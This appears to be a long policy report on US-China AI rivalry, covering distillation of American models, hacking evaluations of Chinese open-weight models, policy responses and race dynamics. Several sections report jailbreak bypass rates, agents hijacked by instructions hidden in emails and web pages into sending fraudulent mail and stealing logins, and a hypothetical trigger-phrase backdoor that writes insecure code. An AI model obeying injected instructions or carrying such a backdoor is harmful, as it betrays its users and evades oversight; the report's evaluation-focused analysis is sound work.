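A distilled model learns most about the tasks in its training data. The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning, so a model trained on their outputs should do best at those tasks. Answers about coding don't supply the many obscure facts that a model learns in its first stage of training.

Long tasks are another problem because the teacher's transcripts mostly show situations that the teacher gets into, so a student that makes an unfamiliar mistake may not recover. A student that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never recovers from an error completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while a teacher that gets 99.9% of steps right completes it 90% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap on long tasks because the student practises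 on its own mistakes.

Hacking tests offer ambiguous evidence of how much Kimi K3 owes to American models' outputs. K3 did much worse on them than American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could not have collected many answers to them. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled reasoning can improve a model's hacking and biology skills even when the data contain little on those subjects. K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into it, since it has few paying customers for that skill.

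Distillation doesn't permanently limit a model to its teacher's level, however. Lambert believes Anthropic once made a version of Claude Sonnet that beat the larger Opus, partly by distilling Opus well. Researchers have also seen student models get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, so using the data well takes skill.

### Learning in the other direction

American developers also learn from Chinese models, usually with permission. Most large open-weight models that American developers released in 2026 started from Chinese weights. Companies also build products on Chinese models. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan.

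Open weights are better for distillation than a paid service. Anyone who runs DeepSeek R1 can read its full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every token, so they can even use Hinton's original method, which trains on those probabilities. R1's licence explicitly allows people to train other models on its outputs. The main legal difference between distilling American models and Chinese ones is therefore consent. American companies forbid rivals to train on their models' answers, while many Chinese companies allow it when they release the weights.

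### Counter-measures and the law

Anthropic has made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract, trained classifiers to recognise attempts, started charging for many blocked requests, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI took similar steps. In its internal test, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

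These figures can't include attempts that the companies fail to notice, and distillers can move to a less protected model. When Fable's safeguards got in its way, Z.ai switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O’Shei objects that honest customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. The American agencies go further and recommend secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, which would also harm any customer wrongly suspected of distilling.

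The law is clearer about how the Chinese labs got access to American models than about distillation itself. Using stolen credit cards or login details is a crime whatever the purpose. Training a competing model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but American AI companies have had such terms for years and, as Interconnects notes, took no action against smaller developers who ignored them. American copyright law is little help, because it generally protects only works with a human author. The American labs are also defending themselves against authors and publishers who say the labs trained on their work without permission.

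According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the US government had not added any company over the distillation allegations to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. A Senate proposal would bar the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models and any models substantially derived from them, including by distillation, so it could also exclude an American model distilled from DeepSeek.

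### What would settle the size of the effect?

The best evidence would be a controlled experiment in which researchers train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power and give only one of them data from Claude. The difference between their scores on private tests would measure the data's effect. Anyone could try this on a small open-weight model, but only the Chinese labs could do it with their real training data. Their records would also show how many of the 190 million exchanges were used to train a finished model.

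The new defences against distillation offer a rougher test of how much Chinese models depend on American outputs. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, Z.ai relied on American outputs enough that restricting them helped delay the model. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, and a model four times the size of GLM-5.4 could be late for many reasons.

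MiniMax's M4 is weak evidence against dependence on American outputs. It came out seven weeks after Anthropic announced its results and improved greatly on M3, though MiniMax could have trained it on data collected earlier. Models that start training in 2027 will be more informative. The November limits on foreign data centres complicate the comparison because they could slow the same labs at the same time, so the most useful cases will be labs that lose access to American outputs but keep enough chips.

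## What risks do Chinese models carry, and how have governments responded?

Governments worry that criminals will misuse Chinese models, that attackers will exploit flaws in them, that the models will spread Beijing's political views, and that foreign customers will come to depend on them. The evidence is strongest for misuse, especially hacking, but any open-weight model of the same ability would carry most of that risk. Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices. As of late November 2026, the US government had discussed limiting how private companies use Chinese models but had not imposed a general ban.

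### How well can Chinese models hack?

The most direct comparison comes from a joint test of Kimi K3 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and CAISI, its American counterpart. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker can take over the network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times.

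With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. Attackers who can keep trying don't need a high rate, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, but the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also deliberately built in a route for the attack. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

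K3 was weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evaluators used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

To measure the American models' full ability, the evaluators switched off external safeguards that ordinary customers can't switch off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore understate how useful K3 would be to a criminal compared with the American models with their safeguards on.

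UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

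Security teams with access to the best closed models can use this lag to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But the lag measures past progress, and the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

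### GLM-5.3 and the first real attacks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and it scored close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier, on ExploitBench. The table shows results from Japan's AI Safety Institute, as reported in the 日本時事新聞 article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Flaws on which it reached the most advanced level (out of 41) |
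|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 averaged 52% of the maximum score. In July, CAISI reported 57% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though the two institutes ran it differently. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included solutions to some of them. The test also left out the protections a real browser puts around this software, so a high score doesn't show that the model can break into someone's computer.

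GLM-5.3 looks less advanced on broader tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combines several hacking tests and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

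In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The ExploitBench scores support their view on exploit writing, but Barry's broader measure does not.

Attackers have started to use Chinese models. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers also use American models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a group that was probably Chinese used Claude to automate almost an entire hacking campaign. Anthropic can ban a customer who does this, but nobody can cut off access to a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

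### Safeguards against misuse

Developers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. A downloaded model has only the trained refusals, which its user can remove. The House committees estimated that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

DeepSeek's early models refused little even before anyone altered them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models. The most secure, an updated version of R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

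GLM-5.2 had better but uneven safeguards. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused to write exploits when evaluators presented the request as a technical task without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones.

Anthropic's researchers found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3 too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter rules on powerful open models, so it has an interest in this result. However, government evaluators had already found similar weaknesses in K3 and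 GLM-5.2.

The improvement from R1 to GLM-5.2 suggests that Chinese developers can train stronger refusals if they choose to. These refusals would stop casual misuse, but not a skilled attacker willing to retrain the model.

### Security flaws

A model can also endanger its own users. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that an AI agent reads while it works, and they hijack the agent if it follows those instructions instead of doing its user's task. In NIST's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

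Remler's report still cited that figure as a present danger in June 2026, although newer Chinese models had replaced the ones NIST tested. GLM-5.2, released the same month, did much better. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it, and it resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. The risk of hijacking therefore depends on the model, and a company choosing one should look at tests of that version.

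A hidden weakness would be harder to find. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code, for example. The House committees warn that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Passing a security test doesn't rule out sabotage, because evaluators can't try every phrase. Having the weights doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads code.

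Data protection depends on where the model runs. People who use a Chinese company's app or API send it their requests, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Remler accepts that running the model locally avoids this, but argues that a local copy is still politically slanted and vulnerable to hijacking. Remler adds that code written with a Chinese model at a start-up could later end up at a defence contractor.

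### Political censorship

Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that "subverts state power", according to Remler. In 2023, Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI systems, trained on material that reflects Western politics, could subtly influence their users.

NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is good evidence of a political slant, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice it. Four times as many could mean 4% of answers compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%. The test also covered only Party narratives, so it can't show whether American models have other slants.

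In the announcement of the finding, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political message is a reason to want independent replication, although the direction of the result is unsurprising given what Chinese law requires.

Remler writes that Chinese models align more closely with the party with each release. NIST's comparison covers only DeepSeek models from 2025, so it can't confirm that trend or show how Kimi K3 or GLM-5.4 would perform.

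Open weights make censorship easier to undo. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But most companies that use a Chinese model for customer service or programming have no reason to retrain it on Chinese politics, and may not notice a slant that their customers seldom encounter.

### Dependence on a foreign supplier

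The House committees compare Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees began investigating Chinese models in April 2026 and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to trace because developers adapt and rename the models.

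Models differ from telecoms equipment in ways that weaken the comparison. Network equipment needs repairs and updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them. Replacing a model is also quicker. The committees say it can take months, while replacing the Huawei equipment took years.

The greater risk is that the developer could charge for later versions or keep them closed. The committees write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American customer could then keep using its old model while competitors moved to better ones.

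Remler thinks Alibaba could also gain influence over hardware. If Qwen becomes the usual model for phones and other devices, chip designers will want their chips to run it well. Alibaba could then help some designers and withhold technical information from others.

### Which risks come from China?

The table separates the risks of any capable open-weight model from those that are specific to Chinese ones.

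| Concern | Any capable open-weight model | Chinese models in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Leading models have had weaker refusals than American ones |
| Security flaws | Attackers can try to hijack any agent, and hidden weaknesses are hard to find | Chinese law obliges developers to help the intelligence services |
| Censorship | The developer's choices affect the model's answers | The law requires political limits |
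| Dependence | Customers need someone to release the next version | Beijing could restrict later versions |

An American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would create much the same misuse problem, whatever its safeguards at launch. Replacing Chinese models with American open-weight ones would therefore address censorship and dependence on China, but leave most of the misuse risk.

### Why defenders want models they can run themselves

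Cybersecurity teams need to examine malicious code, but a closed model's safeguards can mistake this work for an attack. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated its 2026 break-in. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to 凤凰网科技's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese technology article. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and others then formed an alliance that cites this case as proof that defenders need strong models they can run, inspect and modify.

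Z.ai makes the same argument. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company saying "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" but also needs "an open shield". Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. It acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights.

Vetted access to closed models can meet part of this need. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic selected for early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a small company or volunteer project may not get access, and some organisations can't send evidence of a break-in to an outside company. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

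The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need an open-weight model, though not necessarily a Chinese one. In mid-2026, however, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so defenders had limited choice. Attackers also benefit from such models faster than defenders do, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it.

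### What Chinese labs test before a release

Chinese developers publish detailed results on coding and reasoning but have often published much less about safety. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI. Outside evaluators had to measure all three after the model was available for anyone to download.

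Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 two months later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that selected security companies took part and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. It contrasts the temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

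Z.ai reported its scores honestly, at least on ExploitBench, where its figure of about 8.7 points out of 16 was close to the 8.34 that the Japanese institute measured independently. Its security work was less convincing. Fasano and colleagues could still get around the safeguards easily a month after the weights were due to be released. Two weeks also gives software companies little time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model.

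Chinese law requires developers to supply documentation and pass a security assessment before they offer an AI product to the public. Remler describes a central registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The authorities can also demand access to training data and model parameters, and technical standards turn the general rules into specific tests.

These rules give the Chinese state more formal power over a release than most governments have, but they mainly serve a different purpose from the hacking tests. Remler calls the system an instrument of political control because it requires models to support the party's authority and stay open to state supervision. That description may be too sweeping, because a broad security assessment can also cover ordinary hazards. Still, Chinese law did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 with safeguards that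 outsiders could easily bypass.

### Bans and proposed limits

The first restrictions followed DeepSeek R1 and covered government devices. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. Taiwan, several South Korean ministries and American states including Texas imposed similar limits at about the same time. Italy's data protection authority went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. These measures mainly addressed the app and website, which send data to China, and did little about the model weights, which anyone can download and run elsewhere under another name.

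Limits on American companies have been harder to agree on. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) lists whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home among three difficult questions facing officials in July 2026. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Officials were now considering a combination of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using the models without banning them.

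By November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), says that companies such as Airbnb would have to post the information on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, but Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support in the administration. Disclosure would be hard to enforce, because a company may not know that a product it buys contains a renamed Chinese model.

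The House committees recommend that Washington help build an American alternative to Chinese models, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats, and penalise companies that illicitly extract data from American models. The American alternative would help customers most, because they choose Chinese models mainly for their price, performance and adaptability.

These limits would do little about hacking. Requiring Airbnb to disclose that it uses Qwen won't stop criminals from using GLM-5.3, and a ban would take the model away from law-abiding defenders first. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these models' risks only at certain points in the supply chain. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of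 companies whose services governments can regulate. Releasing a model like K3 removes that control, though Clark also expects it to benefit entrepreneurs and countries that want their own AI.

### Testing new models within 72 hours

Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of every advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three. Remler wants the assessments to focus on what a model can do rather than how far it trails American ones. For example, K3 succeeded once on the simulated network, compared with seven times for an American model, but that gap does not make a small company with weak defences any safer from K3.

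CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, has not met that deadline with any of the four models in the table.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | CAISI's assessment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April | 1 May | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 17 September | 34 |

The wait for GLM-5.2 was probably longer than the table shows, because the assessment dated 8 July includes stock market data from 17 July. The K3 assessment came out four days before the weights, so security teams had at least a brief warning.

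Rushed testing can lead to serious mistakes, as the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 show. In the first run, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. The testers then found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never submitted an exploit for scoring. After they changed how their software handled the model's reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. An institute working to a 72-hour deadline could have published the first score and wrongly reassured people about the most capable open-weight hacking model yet released.

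A quick preliminary assessment would still be useful if the evaluators updated it later. AISI and CAISI did this with K3, for which they could run only some of their usual tests. They labelled the results preliminary and gave a wide margin of error. Remler also proposes a classified testing programme and monthly meetings with allies, which could let several institutes share the work.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

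American technology companies disagreed publicly about restrictions in the days before Moonshot released K3's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned policymakers about distillation and the risks of Chinese open models. On 22 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that American companies should be allowed to use good Chinese models. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early, 凤凰网科技 reports. The signatories did not want the dispute over distillation to become a reason to limit open weights in general.

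OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the following weekend, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that day that the company had never called for a complete ban on open-weight models. He wrote that ordinary open models have public value, but that the most powerful ones can't keep their safeguards once anyone can download them. He called for safety tests for all powerful models, action against large-scale distillation and continued limits on chip sales to China.

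Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Open models threaten Anthropic's prices but help Nvidia sell chips and Microsoft rent out servers. OpenAI's position is harder to explain by its business alone, because it also sells closed models but signed the letter while continuing to warn about distillation.

Neither Amodei nor the signatories proposed banning open-weight models altogether, so they disagreed less than the publicity suggested. They differed over whether the government should act before a powerful open model had caused serious harm. Mandatory tests could delay an American release, but the US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights on a Chinese website, so testing Chinese models would mainly help defenders learn what to prepare for.

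GLM-5.3 appeared less than three weeks after Amodei's reply and strengthened the case for acting early. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available, although OpenAI had signed the July letter. Z.ai released the weights anyway after its two-week delay.

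## Does the rivalry make AI harder to govern?

Competition with China makes it harder to pass rules that would slow American AI companies, because opponents can argue that China would catch up. But it has also led to new rules, including export controls on chips and an order in June 2026 that took Anthropic's two best models offline. How strongly the rivalry discourages caution depends on the size of the lead, how much time safety work takes, and whether each country can check what the other is doing.

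### A two-player example

Suppose the United States and China can each develop AI either fast or cautiously, testing every model thoroughly. The table shows how good each outcome is for the United States on an arbitrary scale. China faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| | China is cautious | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **US goes fast** | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best when both are cautious, with a payoff of 4, and worst when it alone slows down, with a payoff of 0. Going fast yields 3 if the other country is cautious and 2 if it is not. If the United States thinks China will be cautious with probability p, caution yields 4p on average and speed yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is better only if p is above two thirds, so an American government that is 60% confident in China's caution will go fast. If China reasons the same way, both countries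 get 2 instead of 4.

More trust would solve this version of the problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If going fast alone is worth 5 rather than 3, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is then the better choice whatever China does, so trust isn't enough, and only an agreement with penalties can make both sides cautious. People who expect advanced AI to give one country lasting power over the other tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who mainly fear that nobody could control it see less to gain from winning.

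### The lead, the delay and the means of checking

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a team's lead affects its caution. In a two-team version, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Full safety (s = 1) means giving up one unit of progress. The follower values its own safe victory at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between them.

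The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the hostility e is 0.5, a lead Δ of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.4 allows 0.8. Halving the hostility raises this limit as much as doubling the lead.

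Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Public benchmarks supply this information every week. Information about how careful a rival is can have the opposite effect, by raising p in the table above.

The best Chinese models were about three months behind in early December. A 30-day test before each release would use up a third of that lead, and a six-month pause in development would more than erase it. Delaying a release loses a company sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow its research. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview for months before the public got a similar model. The race argument is therefore much stronger against rules that delay training than against rules that delay release.

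Compliance is easier to check for hardware than for behaviour. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but would struggle to tell whether engineers had taken a safety test seriously. Open weights help a little, since British, American and Japanese institutes have tested Chinese models without their developers' permission. But Chinese institutes can't download Claude's weights, and neither government can inspect the other's unreleased models.

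### Keep a large lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies should try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The main reason is that powerful AI could replace the people authoritarian governments have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression, so Anthropic wants democracies to set the rules.

The paper also argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a large lead would give democracies "breathing room" and make safety talks with Chinese experts, which Anthropic supports, more productive. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

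The Armstrong model supports the idea that a larger lead leaves more room for safety, but nothing forces the leader to use it. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and a two-year lead over China would not stop the three from racing one another. Anthropic and OpenAI released their September flagship models within three days of each other. The extra time would improve safety only if the American companies agreed to use it for that purpose or their government required them to.

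Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a different objection in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments later want to use the chips to verify an agreement. If China used only Chinese chips, there would be no American hardware there to monitor.

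Ding also doubts that the next two years will be decisive. Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies. This is good reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that a government could field new military AI in "weeks, not years". The finding is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can use a model as soon as its weights are available. Ding mocks predictions of transformative AI as "always two years away", but that was in May, before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

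### Spread American technology

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American chips and software. He has said that American technology should be a global standard, as the dollar is. On this view, selling to China preserves American influence, while refusing to sell creates a rival standard. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips anyway, because Washington could cut off the supply.

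That last point is also the plan's main weakness, since Chinese companies and officials can reason as the military does. Washington gains influence from China's dependence only if it can threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives China a reason to find another supplier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it was allowed to buy while it built up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

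Huang can reply that the controls caused this reluctance. Chan told Congress that the controls of 2022 and 2023 helped put China's chip programme into "high gear". Nvidia alone had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. So Huang's strategy might have worked better if Washington had never restricted sales. Today, selling more chips would strengthen Chinese labs at once and might not make them dependent for long. Nvidia would profit from the sales, just as Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

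Despite their dispute, Anthropic and Huang both want the United States to export its AI widely, but Anthropic would exclude China.

### Negotiate limits

The two countries could also slow down together. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor large groups of AI chips. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times that much computation to train. Supporters of such limits think that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than humans, so the country that built it first would be harmed along with everyone else.

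The strongest objection to a limit on compute is that either side could cheat. Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely, which shows how hard it is to count chips whose owners want to hide them. A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If Moonshot is right that Kimi K3 turns compute into capability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, the same limit now allows a considerably stronger model. Governments would have to agree repeatedly to lower it.

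Chan proposes the more modest step of setting common safety protocols and a way to share information about suspicious use. A skilled attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become alarmed. Companies could counter this by sharing what they see, and neither country would have to slow down or open its data centres to inspectors. Chan still expects a "difficult uphill battle" because the two governments trust each other little.

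### Is Beijing running the same race?

In April 2026, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are more focused on using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools, than on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Chan describes "several different AI races", over model capability, efficiency, adoption and robotics. Robotics is a key target of China's $138 billion national venture capital fund, and the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

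If Chan is right, the two-player example overstates China's reasons to rush towards superintelligence, and the United States could be more careful with its strongest models at less risk. But Chan does not conclude that the countries have stopped competing, and supports selective export controls.

But Chinese companies may build dangerous systems whatever their government's priorities are. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. A model that can manage long projects in a factory can also help with AI research. According to Clark, Moonshot reported that K3 designed a chip for a very small AI model in a 48-hour run. Moonshot did not say that it had used such work to train K3, but the experiment shows that the company is interested in AI that improves AI. Beijing could also change its priorities if an American company showed that superintelligence was within reach.

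It is also unclear whether China would win a race for adoption. Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.

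The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, writes that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that it understood the jailbreak to involve Fable 5. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

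The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including to proactively look for and deal with security problems, DW reports. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks later. The Straits Times connected the launch to the US government having "withdrawn" Fable and Mythos a month earlier, but did not mention that Fable was available again. K3 therefore did not fill a gap left by an absent American model. Moonshot must also have been training K3 well before the order, so the order can't explain how good K3 was.

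The episode both supports and complicates the race argument. Fear of China led officials to restrict an American model, whereas the argument predicts that they would leave it alone. But the order did not stop Z.ai from announcing GLM-5.2 four days later. A longer ban could have damaged the American lead, particularly by keeping Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the company's best models.

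Much of the harm came from how the government acted. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Companies can't plan for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect at once, as they could for a test with known rules. Clark writes that government and industry later developed ways to assess whether a model threatens national security.

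### China as an argument against regulation

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent later said a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use.

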